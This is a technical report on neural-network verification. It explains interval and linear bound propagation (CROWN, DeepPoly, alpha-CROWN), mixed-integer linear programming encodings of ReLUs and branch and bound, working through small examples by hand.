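# Verifying neural networks with bound propagation and mixed-integer linear programming

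## The verification question and what counts as an answer

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. Testing is weaker because it checks only a sample of inputs, so a network can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2019) surveys methods that reason about the whole set at once. This report focuses on bound propagation and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). Bound propagation pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, which is fast but approximate. MILP encodes the network exactly for an optimisation solver, which can be very slow.

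### The network, the inputs and the rule

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes z = Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to z. The activation function studied most in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as one in which every layer applies either ReLU or the identity. One of its examples computes the larger of two numbers as max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions with flat faces and the network computes a linear function plus a constant inside each region.

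The input set is usually a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. For an image classifier, the box contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most some small ε. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe one image benchmark with ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image. For a controller, the box is a range of sensor readings. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons, and five outputs, one per advisory. Katz and colleagues tested their early solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu in *Reluplex* (2017), and the competition still includes ACAS Xu. It also includes a much larger image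 network, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

The rule is a linear condition on the outputs, or several such conditions joined by "and" and "or". A typical example is classifier robustness, which requires the correct label's score to exceed every other label's score throughout the box, giving one inequality per incorrect label.

### One number to minimise

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, turn all these rules into a single question about a single number. Suppose the rule demands c·y > d, where y is the output vector, c a vector of coefficients and d a constant. Add one more layer to the network, with a single output, weights c and bias −d. The new output is

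m(x) = c·y − d,

the margin by which input x satisfies the rule. The rule holds on the whole box exactly when the minimum of m over the box is positive.

When several inequalities must all hold, the margin is the smallest of their separate margins. For example, with three labels, of which the first is correct, the margin is the smaller of y1 − y2 and y1 − y3. When at least one of several inequalities must hold, the margin is the largest of their separate margins. ReLUs can compute both the minimum and the maximum, using the identity for the maximum given above, so the enlarged network is still a ReLU network. Some papers, such as *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), write the rule with ≥ and so accept a minimum of zero. The choice matters only when the minimum is exactly zero.

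A verifier seldom needs the exact minimum margin. One input with a negative margin is a counterexample and disproves the rule. To prove the rule, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out, any valid lower bound on the minimum is enough if it is positive. If the true minimum is 0.4, a guaranteed lower bound of 0.1 proves the rule. A lower bound of −2 is also valid but leaves the question open, even if a million sampled inputs have positive margins.

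### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier reports that the rule is proved, that it is violated (ideally with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. Running out of time counts as "unknown". Competition files describe the counterexample instead of the rule, so "unsat" means the rule is proved and "sat" means it is violated.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false rule as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the rule or finds a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every counterexample a sound verifier reports to be genuine, which is easy to check by running the network on it.

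A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved something false, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but not complete. Verifiers trade completeness for speed, as in bound propagation, which computes a set containing every output the network can produce and usually some it cannot. If every output in this set satisfies the required property, the property is proved. If some outputs violate it, they may be ones the network cannot produce, so the verifier must answer "unknown".

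All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but only some are complete. The competition's scoring also puts soundness first. It awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong verdict. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. Another entrant, SobolBox, is an exception in this literature because it can report "unsat" without proof. It samples the network and optimises from the most promising samples, so the output range it computes may be too small. Its developer describes its "unsat" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

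Papers define "sound" and "complete" in different ways. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, call bound propagation sound but incomplete, in the usual sense. They also call one of their procedures complete because its "false" is always right, although its only other answer is "unknown". *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, likewise defines a complete verifier as one that raises no false alarms. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a complete solver's "violated" must be correct and it must never answer "unknown". The paper on repair calls a gradient search "sound" because the counterexamples it finds are real, even though it can miss some, whereas Bunel and colleagues class algorithms that can only refute rules as unsound. A reader who meets either word should check which verdict it guarantees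 to be correct.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a "yes" comes with a certificate that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case, and none exists unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues gave a proof in 2017, but it had gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired them.

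To certify that a network can break the rule, Sälzer and Lange record which ReLUs are on (the input is positive and passes through) and which are off (the output is zero). They don't use the more obvious certificate, the counterexample itself, because its coordinates are real numbers and the original proof gave no limit on how many digits they might need. Finding a suitable on/off pattern is hard, but once it is fixed, nothing non-linear remains in the network, and a computer can check in polynomial time whether some input fits the pattern and breaks the rule.

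For the other half of the proof they encode 3-SAT, the standard problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. Each Boolean variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and small groups of neurons imitate "and", "or" and "not". Inputs such as 0.5 would spoil the imitation, so every input also feeds a group that computes

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The output condition requires that zero. (The group in the original proof let other values through.) An input that meets the condition is then a satisfying assignment, so a fast verifier would be a fast 3-SAT solver.

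Simplifying the network's shape does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with a single layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide. Proving that a rule holds everywhere is the complement of finding a counterexample, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this version is coNP-hard with two layers. The problem does become easier when the number of ReLUs is capped at a constant, and Sälzer and Lange give a polynomial-time algorithm for that case.

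In practice, a verifier has to consider both the on and off states for only some of the ReLUs. Suppose it has computed pre-activation bounds l and u, so that a neuron's input z lies between them for every allowed network input. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off. In both cases the neuron is called stable. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and k unstable neurons give up to 2^k on/off patterns, or about a million for k = 20. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns, far too many to enumerate. This is why Katz and colleagues, in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), stress that their solver avoids splitting on every ReLU in advance. These counts are worst cases. The original ACAS Xu checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition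 allowed 116 seconds for each check.

### Linear programs, MILPs and branch and bound

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a linear function of real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. A solver either returns an optimal point or reports that no point satisfies the constraints. Some algorithms solve any LP in polynomial time, and solvers routinely handle large ones. A ReLU network becomes an LP once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. The constraints are z ≥ 0 and output = z for a neuron that is on, and z ≤ 0 and output = 0 for one that is off.

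A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program (LP) in which some variables must be integers. In verification these are binary variables, one per unstable ReLU, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Linear constraints tie each binary variable to its neuron, and the resulting program describes the network exactly, so its minimum is the true minimum margin. Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general. Letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 turns the program into an ordinary LP, called the LP relaxation. The relaxation includes every behavior of the network and some that the network cannot produce, so its minimum is a sound lower bound on the true minimum margin.

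Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by searching. Bunel and colleagues describe it as a loop over a list of sub-problems, which at first contains only the original problem. The algorithm picks a sub-problem and splits it, either by cutting the input box in two or by fixing one unstable ReLU as on in one half and off in the other. For each half, it computes a lower bound on the margin, typically from a relaxation, and looks for an input with a low margin. If the lower bound is positive, the half contains no counterexample and the algorithm discards it. If the algorithm finds an input with a negative margin, the search ends with "violated". Otherwise, the half goes back on the list. When the list is empty, the rule is proved. If the algorithm splits on ReLUs and solves an LP for each sub-problem, the search must end, because the LP is exact once every ReLU is fixed. The aim is to discard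 most of the tree long before reaching that point. MILP solvers run a search of this kind internally. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is also a special case, because it ignores the ReLU constraints at first and splits only on neurons it has corrected too often.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

The following network is a piece of an example in the paper by Hosseini and colleagues. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [0, 1], so the input set is the unit square. There are two ReLU neurons and one linear output:

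y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

p = y1 − y2

The question is how large p can be. This is equivalent to the margin problem, because a rule of the form "p never exceeds c" has margin c − p, and minimising that margin means maximising p. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1 the neurons output 0.5 and 1.5, so p = −1 and the maximum is at least −1. Bounds and solvers are needed to find out how much higher it can go. In the original example, p feeds a recurrent neuron that adds it to a running total at every time step, so any slack in the estimate of p can build up.

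### How bounds and solvers divide the work

Bounds must be computed before the MILP can be solved, because the constraints that tie a ReLU to its binary variable use that neuron's lower and upper bounds, l and u, as coefficients. Without finite bounds, there is no exact encoding. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, note that tight bounds are crucial for solving the MILP efficiently. Good bounds also make the program smaller, since each neuron they prove stable removes one binary variable and halves the worst-case number of activation patterns.

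Solvers can also tighten the bounds that propagation produces. An LP solver can minimise and maximise the input of a single neuron under the constraints from all earlier layers, and the resulting range is often narrower than the propagated one. MIPVerify, one of the MILP-based verifiers that Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe, starts from crude intervals and runs the solver only where tighter bounds would improve the encoding. Solvers also produce cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude fractional solutions of the relaxation without excluding any true solution, and a bound-propagation method can use these to tighten its own bounds. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, relies on bound propagation inside branch and bound, strengthens it with cutting planes, and for smaller networks passes its bounds to a MILP solver. The runner-up, vibecheck, also combines bound propagation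 with MILP solving.

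## Computing bounds on every neuron

Pre-activation bounds must be quick to compute because a branch-and-bound search may recompute them thousands of times. A verifier computes them layer by layer, starting from the input, because each neuron's range depends on the ranges of the neurons that feed it. Interval bound propagation stores a lower and an upper number for each neuron, while linear bound propagation stores a lower and an upper linear function, which takes more arithmetic but usually gives narrower ranges. Researchers published the standard versions of both methods between 2018 and 2020, and the best tools of 2026 still build on them.

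### Intervals

Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, and each coordinate of x lies between the matching entries of two vectors, s (the lowest values) and t (the highest). To make a coordinate of z as large as possible, set every x with a positive weight to its highest value and every x with a negative weight to its lowest. Let W⁺ be the matrix that keeps the positive entries of W and has zeros elsewhere, and let W⁻ keep the negative entries in the same way. Then

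l = W⁺s + W⁻t + b

u = W⁺t + W⁻s + b

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the layer's outputs lie between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). These two vectors become s and t for the next layer.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) rearrange the formula to use the centre μ = (s + t)/2 and the radius r = (t − s)/2. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This requires two matrix products per layer instead of four, and the whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

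In the running example, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first neuron's input, x2 − x1, has centre 0 and radius 1, so it lies in [−1, 1] and the neuron is unstable. The second neuron's input, x1 + x2, has centre 1 and radius 1, so it lies in [0, 2] and the neuron is always on. After the ReLUs, y1 lies in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 2]. The output p = y1 − y2 therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 1 − 0 = 1.

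p cannot reach 1, because y1 would have to equal 1 while y2 equals 0. y1 equals 1 only at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where y2 is also 1, and y2 equals 0 only at the origin, where y1 is 0. Both neurons depend on the same two inputs, but interval arithmetic ignores this and treats y1 and y2 as if they could vary independently. The first layer's ranges are exact because the inputs can vary independently, so the bounds first become loose in the second layer.

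Gowal and colleagues recover part of this loss at the end of the network by merging the last linear layer with the rule before evaluating any intervals. A small network from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) shows why this helps. Its two outputs are g + h + 1 and h, where g and h are hidden neurons that are never negative and h is at most 2. The rule is that the first output must exceed the second. Computed separately, the intervals show only that the first output is at least 1 and the second at most 2, which does not settle whether the rule holds. Subtracting the second output from the first before computing intervals cancels h and leaves g + 1, which is at least 1, so the rule holds.

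### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear bound propagation extends this kind of cancellation to the whole network. Its best-known forms are CROWN and DeepPoly, which are nearly the same for ReLU networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh and colleagues developed DeepPoly.

A stable ReLU is already linear, so it needs no approximation. An unstable one has a bend at zero, and the method encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u):

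ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This holds for every z between l and u because the ReLU graph bends upwards and so stays below the line joining any two of its points. The lower line passes through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1

Because α is between 0 and 1, αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. A slope above 1 would break the inequality for positive z, and a slope below 0 would break it for negative z.

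Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). CROWN sets the lower line's slope α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. DeepPoly chooses the slope that gives the smaller area between the two lines, which is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 for slope 1. CROWN and DeepPoly differ only when u = |l|, where CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0. For l = −1 and u = 3, the areas are 6 for slope 0 and 2 for slope 1, so both methods choose slope 1.

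Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by searching for the largest perturbation ε that each method could certify. They tested a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one with seven such layers on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). CROWN certified perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did, but took roughly twice as long.

The triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region around the ReLU, has two lower edges, with slopes 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues keep only one, because keeping both could make the number of constraints multiply from layer to layer.

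The line with the smaller area does not always give the better bound. In the running example, slope 1 gives y1 ≥ x2 − x1, which can be as low as −1, while intervals show that y1 is at least 0. Xu, Shi and colleagues note in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) that choosing slope 0 for every unstable neuron makes the linear bounds provably tighter than intervals. A verifier can also compute both linear and interval bounds and keep the tighter one for each neuron, since both are valid.

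### Substituting back to the input

To bound an output from above, we start with its formula in terms of the last hidden layer. We replace each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line, which gives a linear function of that layer's pre-activations. Each pre-activation is itself a linear function of the previous layer's neurons, so we substitute again, collect terms, and repeat until only the input x remains. The output is then at most a·x + c, for some vector a and number c.

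The maximum of a linear function over a box needs no solver. Set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. If the box contains every image within ε of an image x0, the maximum is

a·x0 + c + ε(|a1| + … + |an|).

A lower bound works the same way, with the lines and the limits exchanged.

In the running example, y1 enters p with a positive coefficient, so it takes the upper line. With l = −1 and u = 1, that gives

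y1 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2.

The second neuron is stable, so y2 equals x1 + x2 exactly. Substituting both,

p ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 − (x1 + x2) = 0.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

Both coefficients are negative, so the largest value is at x1 = x2 = 0, where the bound is 0.5, half the interval bound. Raising x2 raises both y1 and y2, and these effects offset each other before we maximize over the box. The remaining error comes from a single neuron. At the origin its input is 0, so the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line has height 0.5. Since p = 0 at the origin, the true maximum lies between 0 and 0.5.

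In a deeper network, the lines in each layer depend on that layer's l and u. The verifier computes these one layer at a time, treating each hidden neuron as the output and substituting back from it. In Singh and colleagues' example with two hidden layers and inputs between −1 and 1, interval bounds give an upper limit of 7 for the first output. Backward substitution gives an upper bound of x1 + 0.5x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5.

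### Optimising the lower slopes

A fixed rule sets each slope without regard to the property under test. *Fast and Complete* treats the slopes as adjustable parameters instead, and this method became known as α-CROWN. For any given slopes, backward substitution produces a number, the lower bound on the margin. The program computes how that number changes with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains networks, and moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. Any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end of it. This is projected gradient ascent. For an upper bound the program descends instead. (The formula printed in the paper has the outer minimum and maximum the wrong way round.)

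To see the effect, keep the same two inputs but change the output to

q = y1 − (x2 − x1)/2.

The lower line gives y1 ≥ α(x2 − x1), so q ≥ (α − 0.5)(x2 − x1). The minimum of the right-hand side over the unit square is −|α − 0.5|. CROWN and DeepPoly set α to either 0 or 1, and both values give a bound of −0.5. Gradient ascent from α = 0, moving by 0.25 at a time, reaches α = 0.5 in two steps and raises the bound to 0. This is the exact minimum of q, because q equals |x2 − x1|/2.

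However, optimising the lower slopes does not tighten the upper bound on p. That bound uses the upper line for y1 and an exact formula for y2, so it contains no lower slope and stays at 0.5.

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true inequality, so the bound is sound at every step of gradient ascent. Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, but stopping early or settling on worse ones only makes the bound looser.

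This method became so useful because it can match the bound from linear programming and then improve on it. If l and u stay fixed for every hidden neuron, the best possible slopes give exactly the same bound as the LP relaxation, a result that *Fast and Complete* takes from a 2019 paper by Salman and colleagues. But slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers. Better values of l and u tighten the lines there, which improves the final bound. An LP solver can't adjust l and u this way, because making them variables would make the constraints non-linear.

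In the paper's illustration, an LP built from the initial bounds is much tighter than unoptimised linear propagation, but optimised propagation soon becomes tighter than that LP. Solving a new LP built from the improved l and u tightens the result slightly further. According to the paper, optimised propagation is one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

### What the computation costs

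For a network with m layers of n neurons each, the approximate costs are as follows.

| Method | Kept for each neuron | Work to bound the whole network | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two numbers | 2mn² multiplications | 1 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | two linear functions | of order m²n³ | 0.5 |
| α-CROWN | two linear functions, with adjustable lower slopes | the CROWN cost, plus a gradient, at every step | 0.5 |

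The m²n³ figure is from Zhang and colleagues' analysis of CROWN. Bounding all n neurons in a layer means carrying an n × n table of coefficients back through every earlier layer, which takes about n³ multiplications per layer, and the verifier repeats this for each of the m layers. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, intervals need about 20 million multiplications and linear bounds need on the order of 100 billion. The final margin is a single number, so its backward pass carries only one row of coefficients, and nearly all the computation goes into bounding the hidden layers.

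Implementers have tried to reduce the computation these bounds require. Xu and colleagues also describe a forward mode, which expresses every neuron as a linear function of the inputs and updates those functions layer by layer. The forward mode's tables grow with the number of inputs and the backward mode's grow with the number of outputs, so the backward mode suits an image classifier with thousands of pixels and a few classes. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, which combines interval analysis with backward substitution, and identifies backward substitution as the computationally demanding step. GPUPoly matches DeepPoly's precision and is much faster on most networks.

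In 2018, CROWN could handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Graphics processors (GPUs) make the method much faster, because almost all the work is multiplying large matrices, which deep-learning hardware and software are built to do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that the computation moves layer by layer and needs no LP solver. A GPU can also bound many input boxes in one batch, whereas LP solvers are much harder to run in parallel.

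Before 2020, researchers derived the bounds by hand for each type of network. Xu and colleagues automated this with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that treats a network as a graph of operations. Each kind of operation has a rule that turns a linear bound on its result into a linear bound in terms of its inputs. The program applies these rules backward from the output, much as automatic differentiation computes gradients. It processes an operation once it has added up the coefficients from every later operation that uses its result, so networks whose layers branch and rejoin need no derivation of their own.

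### How the slack grows

Having more inputs widens the ranges from the first layer onwards. If every input can move by ε, the range of a first-layer neuron has a radius of ε times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Weights usually shrink as the number of inputs n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n under standard initialisation, but the radius for a fully connected neuron still grows like √n. Going from MNIST's 784 inputs to CIFAR-10's 3,072 would roughly double it. The first-layer ranges are exact, but wider ranges are more likely to straddle zero, and every neuron whose range does so needs an approximation.

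The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b. Applying it twice gives 2a and 2b, so the true ranges double. Intervals double in width with each layer, so after two layers they are twice as wide as they should be, and after ten they are 32 times too wide. If biases keep every ReLU on, linear bounds remain exact here because substitution makes the terms cancel.

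Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l). For a neuron with range [−1, 1] this is 0.5, and for one with range [−4, 4] it is 2. These gaps widen the ranges in the next layer, which makes more neurons unstable and opens larger gaps. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also warn that over-approximation can worsen through the layers. The gaps also grow in recurrent networks, where each time step acts as another layer.

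The 2018 CROWN experiments are consistent with this. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the largest certified change per pixel averaged 0.026 for three layers and 0.010 for four, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. The four-layer network may also be less robust, and exact solvers were too slow at that size to show how much of the drop was due to slack.

A practical measure of the slack is the share of neurons in each layer that are unstable, meaning l < 0 < u. In the running example, the share is one in two. In the network from Singh and colleagues, both neurons in the first hidden layer are unstable, and one of two in the second. For a real network, it helps to compute the shares with intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN, at the intended ε and at a smaller one. If the share climbs towards 100 percent after a certain layer, the bounds stop being informative there. If α-CROWN lowers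 the share sharply, the bounding method was causing the slack. If the share hardly changes, the neurons may really switch on and off within the box, in which case no bounding method can make them stable without splitting the box.

Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, shows how much stability matters. Ladner and colleagues describe how it rewrites an existing network to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. The rewritten problems are harder to verify, and the organisers allow three times as long for them.

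Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds, though often very loose on ordinary networks, can become tight on networks trained using them. Their training loss includes the worst scores that the intervals allow, and they raise ε gradually from zero to keep training stable. They then checked the trained networks with a MILP solver, allowing ten minutes per image before falling back on an LP. The verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that the solvers can't prove safe. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, it fell from a previous best of 19.32 percent to 8.05 percent. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it fell from 78.22 to 67.96 percent. Gowal and colleagues also describe earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, who trained networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs so that a MILP solver would have fewer cases to consider.

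### What current tools use

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, runs on auto_LiRPA and optimises the bounds of hidden layers together with those of the final layer. Its β part adds the on/off decisions made during the search. The runner-up, Vibecheck, includes α-CROWN-style slope optimisation.

Other entrants, such as PyRAT and CORA, rely on zonotopes. A zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share some of these variables, so zonotopes preserve cancellations between them, as linear bounds do. Plain intervals are now rarely the main method. Agate, an early implementation that used them while splitting the input box, proved 254 properties.

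SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how much bound propagation can prove by itself. The tool applies CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits the problem. In the regular track it proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. This comparison overstates the value of splitting and cuts, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the organisers counted it in only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

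## Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

Once every neuron has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, a verifier can write the network as linear constraints with some binary variables. Each linear layer z = Wx + b is already a set of linear equations, so only the ReLUs need an encoding.

### Four constraints for an unstable neuron

Take a neuron with input z and output a = ReLU(z), where l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u. Let δ be a binary variable that equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The big-M encoding consists of four inequalities:

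a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Suppose δ = 0. The third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, which together with the first forces a = 0. The second becomes z ≤ 0, so the neuron can be off only when its input is not positive. The fourth becomes z ≥ l, which holds anyway.

Now suppose δ = 1. The fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with the second forces a = z. The first becomes z ≥ 0, and the third becomes z ≤ u, which holds anyway. At z = 0 the solver may choose either value of δ, and both give a = 0.

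The name comes from the standard optimisation technique of multiplying a binary variable by a large constant M to create a constraint that applies at only one setting of the variable. Here the large constants are u and −l. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the constraints allow exactly the correct pairs of z and a. Applying them to every unstable neuron and adding the linear layers therefore encodes the network exactly, if all the bounds are valid.

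The paper by Bunel and colleagues gives the correct general formula for the encoding, but its worked example has a ≤ z where it should have a ≥ z. Combined with a ≥ 0, the misprint would rule out every negative input to the neuron, so a solver could miss a real counterexample and report the rule as proved.

A stable neuron needs no binary variable because one linear equation describes it, either a = z if it is always on or a = 0 if it is always off.

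Kwiatkowska and Zhang write out a complete program for a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and four ReLUs in two layers. Bound propagation shows that one of the four ReLUs is always on, so the program needs only three binary variables. They want to verify that the first output, y1, is always at least as large as the second, y2. They add the opposite condition, y1 < y2, and ask the solver for any point that satisfies all the constraints. The solver finds none, so the rule holds. A reader can check this by hand, because y1 − y2 equals three times one ReLU output plus another, and neither can be negative. The minimum of y1 − y2 is exactly zero, so the rule would fail if it required y1 to be strictly larger.

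Some networks also take the maximum of several numbers, for example in the max-pooling layers of image classifiers. The same operation appears in robustness rules, which compare the correct label's score with the highest of the others. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) encodes a maximum with one binary variable per candidate, exactly one of which must equal 1. The encoding can leave out any candidate whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound, so good bounds remove binary variables here too.

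### The relaxation is a triangle

An LP relaxation lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. A pair (z, a) then belongs to the relaxation if at least one such δ satisfies all four inequalities. Two of them contain δ, and rearranging each gives a limit on it:

δ ≥ a/u

δ ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l)

A suitable δ exists only if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one. Multiplying a/u ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l) by the positive numbers u and −l gives −la ≤ u(z − l − a), and collecting the terms in a gives

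a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This condition is also sufficient. If it holds, a is at most u, so δ = a/u lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies both limits. Eliminating the binary variable leaves three inequalities in z and a: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the one above. They enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge is the same line that CROWN and DeepPoly use as the upper bound of an unstable ReLU.

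All three corners of the triangle relaxation lie on the ReLU's graph, so no smaller convex region can contain the graph. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the relaxation as a linear approximation to add to exact encodings. Many papers call it the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's verifier.

The triangle has a base of length −l along the z-axis and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. Halving both bounds therefore quarters the area. If better propagation narrows a range from [−1, 3] to [−0.5, 1.5], the area falls from 1.5 to 0.375, and the largest error, at z = 0, falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

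### The price of one shared constant

Several early verifiers used a single constant M = max(|l|, |u|) in place of the two bounds, which gives

a ≤ Mδ

a ≤ z + M(1 − δ).

This encoding is still exact when δ is restricted to 0 and 1, but its relaxation is looser. Eliminating δ as before gives a ≤ (z + M)/2, a line that reaches zero at z = −M even if the neuron's input never goes that low.

For l = −1 and u = 3, the shared constant is 3. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach 0.75 (at δ = 0.25) with separate bounds and 1.5 (at δ = 0.5) with the shared constant. The shared constant also increases the area of the relaxation from 1.5 to 3.5. The difference is larger when the range is more lopsided. For l = −0.1 and u = 10, the relaxed output at z = 0 can reach about 0.1 with separate bounds and 5 with a shared constant. The two versions agree only when u = −l.

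Tjeng and colleagues use separate bounds rather than a shared constant, and their experiments show that the difference is large. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026), which proposes an encoding based on the signs of the weights, incorrectly presents the shared constant as the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues.

### The running example, solved exactly

In the running example, the first neuron has input x2 − x1 with bounds −1 and 1, and the second is always on. The program for the largest possible p has one binary variable:

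maximise y1 − x1 − x2

subject to 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≥ x2 − x1

y1 ≤ δ

y1 ≤ x2 − x1 + 1 − δ

δ = 0 or 1

The solver starts with the LP relaxation. Adding the two upper limits on y1 cancels δ and gives the upper line that CROWN used, so the bound is again p ≤ 0.5. The relaxation reaches this bound at x1 = x2 = 0, with δ = 0.5 and y1 = 0.5.

The solver then branches on δ. With δ = 0, y1 is 0 and p = −x1 − x2, which is at most 0. With δ = 1, y1 is x2 − x1 and p = −2x1, which is also at most 0. The exact maximum of p is therefore 0, which the network reaches everywhere along the edge x1 = 0.

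Suppose the rule is that p never exceeds 0.25. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1 on p, and linear propagation and the LP relaxation both give 0.5, so none of them can prove the rule. The MILP proves it with a margin of 0.25, but requires solving two more LPs.

### What better bounds do for the solver

Besides removing binary variables, better bounds shrink the triangles of the neurons that remain unstable.

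At each node of its search, the solver solves an LP that contains the triangles of all the neurons not yet fixed. Smaller triangles raise the lower bound on the margin, so the solver can discard more nodes early. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that a tighter relaxation can shrink the search tree considerably. Bound propagation runs before the search starts, so the verifier computes the initial bounds once and uses them at every node.

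If the bounds are tight enough to make the LP minimum at the first node positive, the solver proves the rule without branching. This is common on networks trained for robustness.

### MIPVerify, 2017 to 2019

Researchers had encoded neural networks as MILPs before Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake built MIPVerify, but mostly for small networks. MIPVerify made it practical to combine bounds with MILP. Its results are now dated, but they remain some of the clearest evidence of how much bounds matter.

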